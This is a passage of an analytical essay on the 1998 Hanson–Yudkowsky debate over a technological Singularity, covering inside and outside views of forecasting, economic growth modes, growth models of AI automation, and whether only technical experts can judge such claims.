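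This was a fair demand, and it makes the two methods less different than either man suggested. A simulation also depends on past cases, because people learn its rules by observing other things. An engineer who simulates a new bridge relies on properties of steel that others have measured thousands of times. Yudkowsky's rules about minds, however, came largely from introspection and from a design that nobody had run.

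### A planet falling into the Sun

Yudkowsky's best example was a planet on course to hit the Sun. He imagined people agreeing that heat melts ice and evaporates water, but seeing no reason to expect the whole planet to vaporise, because the Earth's core is hot and causes only a few volcanoes. Hanson answered that even a trend line of temperature would get everyone's attention, and that a simulation based on well-understood physics would be more persuasive.

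By a rough calculation, if the Earth stopped in its orbit, it would fall into the Sun in about 65 days. Halfway through that time, it would have covered only a sixth of the distance. If its temperature kept pace with the stronger sunlight, it would be about 27°C warmer, which nobody could miss. But a forecaster who drew a straight line through the starting temperature and that reading would expect only another 27 degrees or so by day 65, and would need the law of gravity to know that the planet will vaporise.

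Yudkowsky also argued that there are no precedents because anything like a Singularity would have destroyed life as we know it, leaving nobody to cite it. This is a good reason not to make too much of the lack of precedents, but it isn't evidence that a Singularity will happen. Hanson pointed out that the possibility of unforeseen catastrophes is no argument for any particular one. Deadly events can also be visible from a safe distance. Astronomers see supernovas in other galaxies. They have seen nothing there that looks like an intelligence explosion, though that may be because technological civilisations are very rare.

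Damien Sullivan thought supernovas and computer crashes were the wrong events to compare with a Singularity, because they are big, simple and destructive, whereas a Singularity would be a sudden increase in complexity. He asked for a phenomenon that had destroyed life as it then existed while making the world more complex. His closest examples were crystallisation and the spread of bacteria through the early oceans, and he wasn't sure of either. He excluded the rise of humans because it was sudden only in geological terms. Large animals in Africa and Eurasia coped with it, at least until people developed farming and industry.

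Sullivan's test is more relevant than a search for merely sudden changes. If the world has passed it only once or twice in four billion years, such jumps are extremely rare per century, but we can infer little from that rate about a century in which people are trying to cause one.

### Inside and outside views

Psychologists had already named the two ways of forecasting. An *inside view* builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand. An *outside view* starts from the outcomes of similar cases, called a *reference class*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic.

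The standard example is a textbook project that Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgement and decision making for the Israeli education ministry. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and they guessed that they would finish in about two more years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. According to Collins in *The outside view*, about 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Fox had known about the other teams when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

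The outside view worked here because Fox could recall several earlier teams doing nearly the same job. Anyone who wants to take an outside view of the Singularity first has to decide which past cases it resembles.

### The economy's past accelerations

Hanson compared a Singularity to the great accelerations in economic growth. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message he sent to the Extropians list in June, describes the history of the world economy as a sequence of *growth modes*. In each mode, the economy grows exponentially at a roughly constant rate until a much faster mode takes over. Hanson thought another mode might begin within about fifty years.

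He set out the analysis in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in 2000. The revised paper uses 54 estimates of total world output, reaching back to two million BC. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked out early output from population, on the assumption that income per person had long been roughly constant. Hanson's preferred model has three modes of economic growth, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison:

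| Mode | Time to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculated that if such a mode became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

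Hal Finney pointed out on 26 September that Hanson's own curve fitting suggested a Singularity sometime in the next century. Using Yudkowsky's example, he wrote that we can't be certain we're falling into the Sun, but the data point towards "catastrophic warming a few decades ahead". He added that it was hard to give such projections much credence without a model of why the changes happen. Finney's remark shows that someone could expect a great acceleration whether they judged by mechanism or by history. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what would cause it and who would take part than about whether it would happen.

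The projection is much more precise than the data justify. Two population estimates, ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC, cover more than 99% of the period. Those figures alone imply a doubling every 221,000 years, so the hunting mode is nearly a line drawn through two points. There are only three speed-ups to learn from, and one of them compares economic growth with growth in brain size. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%) but put the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

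The date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions put it between 2067 and 2120. Hanson's preferred model, when given only the data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. Since then, growth has fallen short of the model. The model implies growth of about 5.5% a year around 2020, halfway through the change to the industrial mode, but the world economy has grown by closer to 3% in normal years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

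Later attempts to model the same history have had the same trouble with data. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had built such a model, thought the figures were so bad that mathematics might add little to "hand-wavy verbal debate". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, published an essay on its own model, which drew on Hanson's work. The essay concluded that nobody can be sure whether this time is different. Another of the foundation's reports argues that growth has sped up greatly over human history for reasons that nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another acceleration. The data can support that conclusion, but they can't support a forecast that the economy will double in a matter of weeks.

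### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky recalled Hanson suggesting at a conference in Oxford that they check whether his theory fitted past growth rates. This surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers. He defended himself by dividing forecasting problems into three kinds:

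- **Every part is predictable.** Engineers can plot the course of the first moon rocket before anyone launches it. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view.
- **There are many cases with similar causes.** Here, as with Kahneman's textbook, the outside view does better.
- **Something new changes the causes themselves.** People then argue about which past cases are similar, so the outside view fails. The best available method is a *weak inside view*: picture the causes, and draw only loose conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

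A forecaster using a weak inside view can predict that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve. For example, Yudkowsky was confident that engineers who thought a million times faster than humans would make faster progress, whatever Moore's law had done before. This claim is hard to dispute, but much weaker than his 1998 estimate that a Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first superhuman AI.

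Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Faster progress overall doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't imply that one machine will leave all the others behind. Hanson also gave a probability of a quarter to a half that his own series of growth modes would fail to continue roughly as before.

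Hanson wanted to test ideas on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones, and he proposed Douglas Engelbart's work as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart planned to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked documents on which the web later relied. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that such tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

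Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's computer mouse with a self-improving AI. People still had to do the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools, as they do with chip-design software. But the tools did not take over the world, and that is a useful warning to anyone who expects explosive growth whenever tools are used to improve tools.

Hanson said he was relying on abstractions from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades on many different systems, and not on mere analogies. Yudkowsky replied that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". If he had to compare AI with anything, he would choose the dawn of life, and only to show how large the change would be. He argued that nobody could have predicted the first molecule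 that copied itself from trends in the lifeless universe, although someone who understood the chemistry might have.

### Choosing the cases

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that everyone who took an outside view used a different reference class and got a different answer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared the Singularity with Moore's law, which implies continued smooth doubling. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, which implies a sudden jump to a faster rate of growth. An online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world and said those had a success rate of 0%.

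The choice of reference class largely determines the forecast, and the outside view has no rule for making that choice. The commenter's class, unlike the others, consists of beliefs about the future. It can help us judge how far to trust people who make such predictions, but it contains no evidence about how machines improve.

Yudkowsky preferred to follow the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas argued in 1976 that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists need to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the limits of technology.

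Yudkowsky thought Moore's law was a relationship of the same fragile kind. He once asked why Kurzweil's graph continued at the old pace past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought it should break the trend, since human engineers had set the old pace.

The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky had used to explain k, is also an example of a trend that would have misled people. As the physicist Enrico Fermi withdrew a control rod in steps, the neutron level rose each time and then levelled off. Someone who had only the graph would have expected the same at the next step. Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing, and it did. He could calculate when this would happen because physicists understood neutrons and uranium very well, but Yudkowsky acknowledged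 that nobody understood the possible designs of minds nearly so well.

He therefore proposed testing models of the intelligence explosion against history. He listed observations with very different patterns, such as the straight-line rise in chess ratings and the evolution of human brains, which didn't need ever longer periods for each advance. He argued that no single past curve should stand for the intelligence explosion. People on each side should write down how much ability they think a mind gains from more hardware, more speed or better design, then discard any model that gets the known cases wrong.

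This largely provides what Hanson asked for in 1998, because it would make the small analogies explicit and let others check them. The difficulty remains because several models can fit the past and still predict different futures. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own made only vague predictions.

### Growth models that use both

Economists now do something close to what Yudkowsky proposed, though they mostly model the whole economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), begins with two opposing scenarios. In one, AI automates research and sets off a rapid acceleration. In the other, AI is "business as usual", since people have been automating work for 150 years, through electricity, engines and computers, and American incomes have kept growing by about 2% a year. Jones adds that those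 inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the scenarios in one model. Work consists of many tasks, and machines get better at their tasks faster than people do at theirs. As machines take over more tasks, output grows and pays for more research, which leads to more automation. But the tasks are *weak links*, so a shortage of any one of them holds back the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at a share s of today's economy, total output would rise by a factor of

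(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. If s is one third, output rises by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, and more than triples when σ is 0.75.

They set most of the other numbers from American economic history. This took some guesswork. No agency records which tasks were automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". They found that if automation had stopped in 1950, productivity in private businesses would have grown 87% less after that.

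The forecast also depends on whether AI is compared with American business as a whole or with the computer industry. In business as a whole, machines gained on people by 3.6% a year. If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the computer industry, machines gained by 9.5% a year. If the whole economy becomes like that, incomes go to infinity before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Both forecasts use the same equations, in which growth explodes if total feedback is above 1. The model's measure of that feedback is 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers.

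The model also shows why past growth may reveal little about how the process ends. Jones and Tonetti tried different assumptions about whether machines can eventually do every task. With the figures for business as a whole, growth is almost identical for the next 75 years whether machines can eventually do everything or people must always do 3% of the tasks. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to a low rate in the second, and an economist could not predict which from the earlier data.

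Other modellers base their work on recent AI progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect research in different industries, so that advances in one help the others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and therefore expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with nearly 10% in Jones and Tonetti's fast case.

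The result can also depend on the form of the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces some of today's models of AI to models of economic growth, including one the economist Michael Kremer built to explain a million years of population history. These models usually make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level, A. If the power is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, as with y² in Yudkowsky's equation. But if the rate is A × log A, growth is still faster than exponential, though A never becomes infinite.

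Data may not be enough to show which formula growth follows. Suppose the rate of improvement depends on the current level of intelligence, A. As A rises from 10 to 1,000, the formulas A × log A and A to the power 1.24 both predict that the rate will increase about 300-fold, because log A and A to the power 0.24 both roughly triple. But only the second formula produces growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

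Ord suggests a more concrete measure, the *generation time*, which is the length of each round of improvement. Growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large each improvement is. An AI developer can measure how long it takes to build a model and use it to help build the next, without first deciding whether AI is more like farming, the computer industry or the origin of life.

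## Must you understand the technology to assess the claim?

An AI developer can measure its own generation time, but most people who wonder whether to expect a Singularity don't work for one. Yudkowsky's expertise claim was that such people could believe in a Singularity but could not argue for it. He stated the claim in several ways during September 1998, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

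### Three versions of the claim

In mid-September Hanson asked Yudkowsky to state his theory concisely, and to say where he got it and whether anyone else used it. Yudkowsky replied on 17 September that he could state the hypothesis briefly, but that the valid reasons for believing it were "accessible only through technical knowledge, as is usually the case". This is the most demanding version of the requirement to understand the technology, because people without technical knowledge would have no access to the reasons for the claim.

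The best case for requiring technical understanding comes from ordinary science. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layman who gets the use of an observatory to check a claim in astronomy. He wouldn't know how to work the instruments and might well break them. If he got a result that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that he had made a mistake. To check a claim, you have to be able to tell a discovery from your own mistake, and that usually takes training.

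On 25 September Yudkowsky gave a milder version, that outsiders can be "memetic followers", who have picked up the idea and believe it, but can't argue about the technology. This is often true, because a follower doesn't know which premise a new objection challenges, or whether a small change to the argument would answer it. Yudkowsky counted himself as a follower on nanotechnology. He believed in it but was too busy with AI to learn molecular engineering, so he didn't argue about it.

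The same post contains a third version, that two people in different professions who hold strong opinions can't change each other's minds. The best argument for this is that someone who works for years on one kind of problem develops an intuition for what usually succeeds, often without being able to state a rule. A chess master may reject a move at a glance and be able to say little more than that it looks bad. A programmer and an economist have trained on different problems, so different things seem obvious to them, and neither can give the other years of experience by explaining it. Yudkowsky thought this explained the whole dispute. He wrote that economists study limits while AI programmers think about systems that can rewrite themselves, so it was no surprise that Hanson looked for the limits and he looked for the power.

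But intuition is only as reliable as the feedback that trained it. A chess master learns by losing games, and a programmer soon finds out whether a program runs. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had seen a machine become superintelligent, so neither had such feedback on the question they were arguing about. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* also cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. And professional habits could explain Yudkowsky's confidence as well as they explain Hanson's doubts, so they give an outsider no reason to side with the programmer.

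### The exchange of 17 to 27 September

Hanson had remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected in his post of 17 September, naming Moravec and Drexler as allies. He said he couldn't think of a major technologist in these fields who had heard of the strong version of the Singularity and preferred a soft one. He also admitted that he couldn't visualise nanotechnology, and he took Drexler's word that it would allow very high computing power.

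In his post of 25 September, Yudkowsky advised anyone who wanted to know what nanotechnology could do to ask Drexler or go to work for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. Hanson replied about an hour later that asking Drexler "has some obvious problems with bias" and that it would be better to evaluate Drexler's arguments. He also asked Yudkowsky not to blame their disagreement on any failure to understand AI. He thought he could match any credentials Yudkowsky had in AI, physics or nanotechnology.

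This was a serious problem for the expertise claim, because Hanson understood the technology and was still not convinced. Yudkowsky answered that afternoon by changing what the claim required. He was sure Hanson understood AI well enough to have original ideas in it, but thought Hanson's more powerful intuitions were in social science. He now thought the important thing was a person's specialty, the subject they think of as their own. He gave himself as the reverse example, since he had picked up an idea about barter from a program module that took him a month to write. He wrote that two people with different specialties would "inevitably" disagree about something as unknown as superintelligence, even if both could invent things in the field.

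The new version is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an informed critic has the wrong specialty. It also proves less, because if even a capable AI researcher can lack the right intuitions, understanding the technology isn't enough to settle the matter. Yudkowsky would have to show that his own intuitions are the right ones.

Yudkowsky said he had evaluated Drexler's arguments and found them OK as far as he could tell. But he didn't think being very bright and knowing basic physics and chemistry was enough for him to understand them properly. Drexler "doesn't sound like a crank" and had said nothing Yudkowsky knew to be false, so Yudkowsky felt he had no choice but to trust Drexler's conclusions.

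That evening, Damien Sullivan replied to Yudkowsky that he hadn't read Drexler's book but that most chemists he knew laughed at it. He stayed neutral because, he said, Drexler might have some nice equations, but the chemists had experience with reactions. Sullivan had also looked at Hanson's website, which showed that Hanson studied physics from 1977 to 1984 and worked in AI from 1984 to 1993 before turning to economics. Yudkowsky was nineteen, and Sullivan pointed out that Hanson had spent half of Yudkowsky's lifetime in AI and asked what Hanson's specialty was supposed to be.

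Yudkowsky declined to pursue this on 26 September. He said he couldn't win an argument about who had more experience, "almost by definition". He added that among people who understood enough to change the world, experience beyond a few years of hard work was irrelevant. He called comparing the qualifications of two very bright people "nothing but an ad hominem challenge". He said he had never implied he was better at the subject than Hanson, only that people from different fields would find it hard to communicate.

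The next morning Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, replied to Yudkowsky that there was some truth in this. He wrote that he tended to see social issues in terms of rules and procedure, where an economist would see scarcity and bargaining. He called physics and economics "memetically imperialistic", meaning that their practitioners like to apply them to other subjects, though he thought they probably had good reason, since both fields had produced real results. His description fits both Hanson and a programmer who learns about barter by writing code.

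In ten days Yudkowsky went from claiming that the valid reasons were inaccessible without technical knowledge to claiming that people in different fields see things differently. He also went from rejecting all analogies to accepting small ones. Neither man gave up his main conclusion, but an economist's questions led a programmer to revise his position twice, which counts against the view that people in different professions can't change each other's minds.

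### Would anyone qualify?

Earlier that month, on 11 September, Yudkowsky had listed the subjects on which a rational debate about the Singularity depends:

1. progress in computing technology
2. how a seed AI would develop
3. what technology enhanced minds would produce
4. the neurotechnology needed to enhance human brains
5. the cognitive science of what enhancement does to a mind
6. how human society would develop in the meantime

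Someone who understood all six subjects would need to be a chip engineer, an AI researcher, a molecular engineer, a neuroscientist, a psychologist and a social scientist. Nobody in the debate was all of these. Some routes to a Singularity use fewer subjects, but even Yudkowsky's shortest argument needed two. He argued that enough intelligence yields nanotechnology, which can turn the planet into a computer, and he took the nanotechnology on trust. If only people who understand all of the technology can argue for the forecast, then Yudkowsky couldn't argue for his own.

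He could reply that he argued only about the AI and left the nanotechnology to Drexler. Most science divides the work this way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of light produced particles containing charm quarks. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and another 50 collecting data. They looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 events. One of the physicists told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the work, and that many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any of its members.

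But the physicists' trust in one another was based on more than a good impression. Their detectors worked, they met to argue about how to analyse the data, and they expected another group to produce a better measurement within about three years. Yudkowsky's chain of trust ended in a book of calculations about machines that nobody had built. The rule he used for Drexler would also justify trusting many other people. Someone who knows neither AI nor economics may find that Yudkowsky and Hanson both sound sane and say nothing obviously false, but can't believe them both.

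Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that experts also depend on authority, especially when a claim crosses from one field into another, and that telling people to master every relevant field is no solution. Dividing the argument among specialists also leaves none of them responsible for combining their judgments. Suppose three experts each consider their own step 80% likely, provided the earlier steps succeed. An outsider can multiply these probabilities and find that the conclusion is only 51% likely, even though each expert is fairly confident.

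Yudkowsky seems to have thought that outsiders could assess part of the argument. He wrote on 11 September that a debate needs a specific model with "challengeable assumptions", and six days later he posted a list of eight assumptions that arguments for a Singularity draw on. One was that humans don't have the best intelligence possible, and another was that somebody could write software that exceeds human intelligence with less computing power. Few readers could judge the assumption about software, but anyone who reasons carefully can ask whether the assumptions lead to the conclusion. For example, they don't lead to a takeoff of hours or months without some figure for how quickly each improvement follows the last.

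### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig thinks outsiders should usually defer. If you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you could never understand the expert's evidence. You can raise objections, but you must let the expert judge them. When the best experts disagree, you should suspend judgement, or admit that you are choosing a side on some basis other than reason. On this advice, someone who regarded Hanson and Yudkowsky as equally expert should have had no opinion about the speed of a takeoff.

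Hardwig also argues that experts can test each other's arguments, so they don't need to care much about each other's motives. Laymen can't test the arguments, so they may reasonably ask whether an expert is biased, protecting colleagues or unwilling to admit a mistake. When Yudkowsky refused to compare qualifications, he was therefore right that the comparison added little to his discussion with Hanson. But some other readers of the list had little besides qualifications to judge by.

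Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, is more hopeful about outsiders. In *Experts* (2001), he suggests five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records.

**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a novice can tell whether it is true, and *esoteric* if not. The claim that a programming cortex would make an AI much better at writing code was esoteric in 1998. The claim that 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4 is exoteric, and so is the observation that this sum assumes every doubling takes the same amount of research. Goldman adds that a novice who can't judge the statements in a debate can still learn something from how it goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered,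 the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, polished replies can come from practice at debating.

By this test, Hanson did better on speed. He asked repeatedly how fast the opportunities for improvement would arrive, and on 25 September Yudkowsky answered only by asking why anyone with the will and the technology would go slowly. A reader needs no knowledge of AI to see that this answer doesn't give a rate. Yudkowsky did better on the limits of intelligence. He challenged Hanson to say what they were, and Hanson's reply that day didn't name any, though he had argued earlier in the debate that people make the easiest improvements first.

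**Agreement.** More experts on one side add weight only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim in question, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The evidence from both together favours H by

[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | H is true) / P(Y agrees with X | H is false)]

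Suppose X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. A novice who started at even odds should then be 80% confident in H when X believes it. If Y also believes H, having judged it independently and with equal reliability, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and confidence rises to 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and confidence stays at 80%. Y's agreement would also add nothing if Y followed X only 40% of the time, as long as Y was equally likely to do so whether X was right or wrong.

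So counting the names that Yudkowsky gave on 17 September isn't enough. He wrote that Vinge's idea had "transformed" his life when he first read it, and that he didn't think debate could change such immediate reactions. His agreement therefore adds little evidence for Vinge's general idea, although his work on seed AI was his own. Technologists who expect a sudden Singularity may also be more likely to choose fields such as AI and nanotechnology. If so, the majority opinion in those fields partly reflects who joined them. Surveys have the same selection problem. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Bostrom later relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the polls.

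Hanson clearly had the better credentials in AI, with nine years of professional research against none. But credentials mostly show that someone has learned a field's accepted methods, and there was no accepted method for predicting how a self-improving machine would behave. His credentials are therefore good evidence that he wasn't disagreeing out of ignorance, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

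**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Researchers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap could arise because companies fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a reader who knew nothing else would be wise to trust the non-profit studies more. Hanson's warning about Drexler also concerned interests. Drexler had spent years promoting nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky had just published a design for a seed AI. Hanson had less at stake, although as an economist he had some interest in arguing that economics applied.

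Today the interests are much larger, and it is harder to tell which claims they favor. A forecast of explosive progress may attract investors to an AI company, but it may also attract regulators. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who also has money in AI, accusing some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations to protect their companies from competitors. When everyone has an interest, we can't use this test to decide whom to believe, though a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest still deserves extra weight.

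Goldman thinks the remaining kind of evidence, a record of earlier successes and failures, may be the novice's best guide.

### Talking the talk

"Someone who understands the technology" could mean someone who can build it or only someone who can follow what the builders say. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish these on a scale of expertise. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) describe the lowest level as beer-mat knowledge, the sort of fact that might appear on a coaster but doesn't let anyone do anything. Knowing how a bishop moves, for instance, doesn't make you a chess player. Next comes popular understanding, suitable only for settled science, and then knowledge from reading a field's own literature, which may miss what people in the field consider important. Above these are *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a subject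 as its practitioners do, and *contributory expertise*, the ability to add to it.

Collins is his own main example of interactional expertise. According to a review in American Scientist, he studied physicists searching for gravitational waves and learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he can't do the experiments or the mathematics. Someone like this could reasonably claim to be qualified to argue about a technology without being able to build it.

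This is a sensible way to read Yudkowsky's milder version. The Singularity isn't settled science, so a person who has read only popular accounts can't tell which objections the researchers have already answered and which still worry them. But an economist or philosopher can learn this by spending a lot of time talking to researchers.

People without official qualifications can also have useful knowledge. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied what happened after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Local sheep farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew a great deal about how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the hills, both of which mattered for limiting the contamination. The government's scientists knew little about sheep but were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. Yudkowsky could fairly cite this case against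 anyone who dismissed him for having no degree. Hanson could cite it too, because a forecast about how fast a technology will change the world depends partly on firms, money and institutions, which a programmer may know little about.

### Should two honest experts go on disagreeing?

Yudkowsky thought that he and Hanson would inevitably disagree because neither could pass on his intuitions. A theorem in economics and statistics suggests otherwise. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. *Priors* are the probabilities people would assign before they had any relevant information. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

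Suppose Yudkowsky and Hanson both start at even odds on a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's work on AI design gives him evidence that is four times as likely if a hard takeoff is coming, so he moves to 80%. Hanson's study of economic growth gives him separate evidence that is half as likely if one is coming, so he moves to 33%. They tell each other only these two percentages. If each trusts the other to have weighed his evidence properly, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and multiply 4 by ½, so both end up at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

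Neither man has put his intuition into words. Trained intuition may be a good reason why an expert can't explain an opinion, but it isn't by itself a reason for others to ignore that opinion, or for the expert to ignore other people's. Combining two opinions doesn't always give a result between them. If both men had reached 80% from separate evidence, each should have gone up to 94%.

People do go on disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, thank Yudkowsky, Sullivan, Finney and Bostrom, among others, for their comments, so several people from the 1998 debate were still discussing the matter years later. Cowen and Hanson report that versions of Aumann's result still hold when people make mistakes in reasoning or aren't quite sure of each other's honesty. But the result requires a shared prior. Two people who begin with different priors can hear each other out completely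 and still disagree.

Cowen and Hanson think that the differences mostly arise because each person starts out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise such self-favouring beliefs in others, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest, by which they mean that people break standards they hold everyone else to, not that they lie. Yudkowsky came close to this when he told Hanson that a demand for proof was "just your profession speaking", although he admitted in the same post that his own argument was a professional intuition.

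The charge of dishonesty depends on how strictly one takes the requirement of a shared prior, and philosophers and economists disagree about that. Two people may have different ideas of what rate of change is normal without any view about who is cleverer. Aumann's theorem also assumes that people have definite probabilities to exchange. In September 1998 Yudkowsky and Hanson mostly exchanged arguments. By 2008 they had rough probabilities for a sudden takeoff by a single AI, which by Hanson's account differed by more than a factor of ten. Both knew the theorem by then and still disagreed. An outsider can infer that at least one of them gave the other's judgement too little weight, or that they started from different priors, but can't tell which of them was closer to the truth.

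### What builders know now, and what they keep private

In 1998 Yudkowsky trusted his conclusions because he could visualise the system he was designing. Nobody can do this with the systems that developers now train. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which publishes the company's interpretability research, calls it a surprising fact that nobody really knows how language models work internally. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described his team's turn to more "pragmatic" interpretability research, based on tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

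This weakens the idea that people who build the technology can see where it leads. They know a great deal that outsiders don't, such as which training methods work and what tends to go wrong. But much of this knowledge comes from running experiments and measuring the results, and a competent outsider with access to the same models could make many of the same measurements.

Outsiders often don't have access to the relevant models and evidence. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model, so a professor who had tested only the models on sale that week, even one who understood neural networks well, would probably have underestimated what AI could do in mathematics. METR had the skill to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but readers can't check its reasoning against the evidence that the company redacted. Yudkowsky's followers could in principle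 have learned enough about AI to argue about it, but only a company, or someone with the power to inspect it, can reveal the results of its private experiments.

Some of the disagreement may not be technical. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute over whether AI will transform society to three questions: whether intelligence has to be biological and how we could recognise it if it doesn't, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles to it. They argue that science can't prove any answer to these questions, and that the debate needs more political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology. In support, they mention Geoffrey Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in disposition, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed". But Hinton was talking about whether the outcome would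 be good or bad, not whether AI will transform society.

They are most convincing about how far ahead to predict, because that depends on how much speculation a person will accept. On biology, the argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that machines can do the research, whether or not a philosopher would call them intelligent. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about whether they can, and a reader doesn't need a theory of consciousness to weigh it.

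The question about innovation and obstacles is largely the one economists try to answer when they estimate r, the returns to research effort. AI engineers have no special authority there, so Fisher and Severini are right to want other kinds of expert. But the question is still factual, and better data would help answer it. Many existing estimates come from people outside the AI companies, who had to use rough substitutes for research effort, such as the number of published papers. The companies have much better records of how many people and how much computing power went into each improvement.

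## How well have specialists and outsiders predicted AI?

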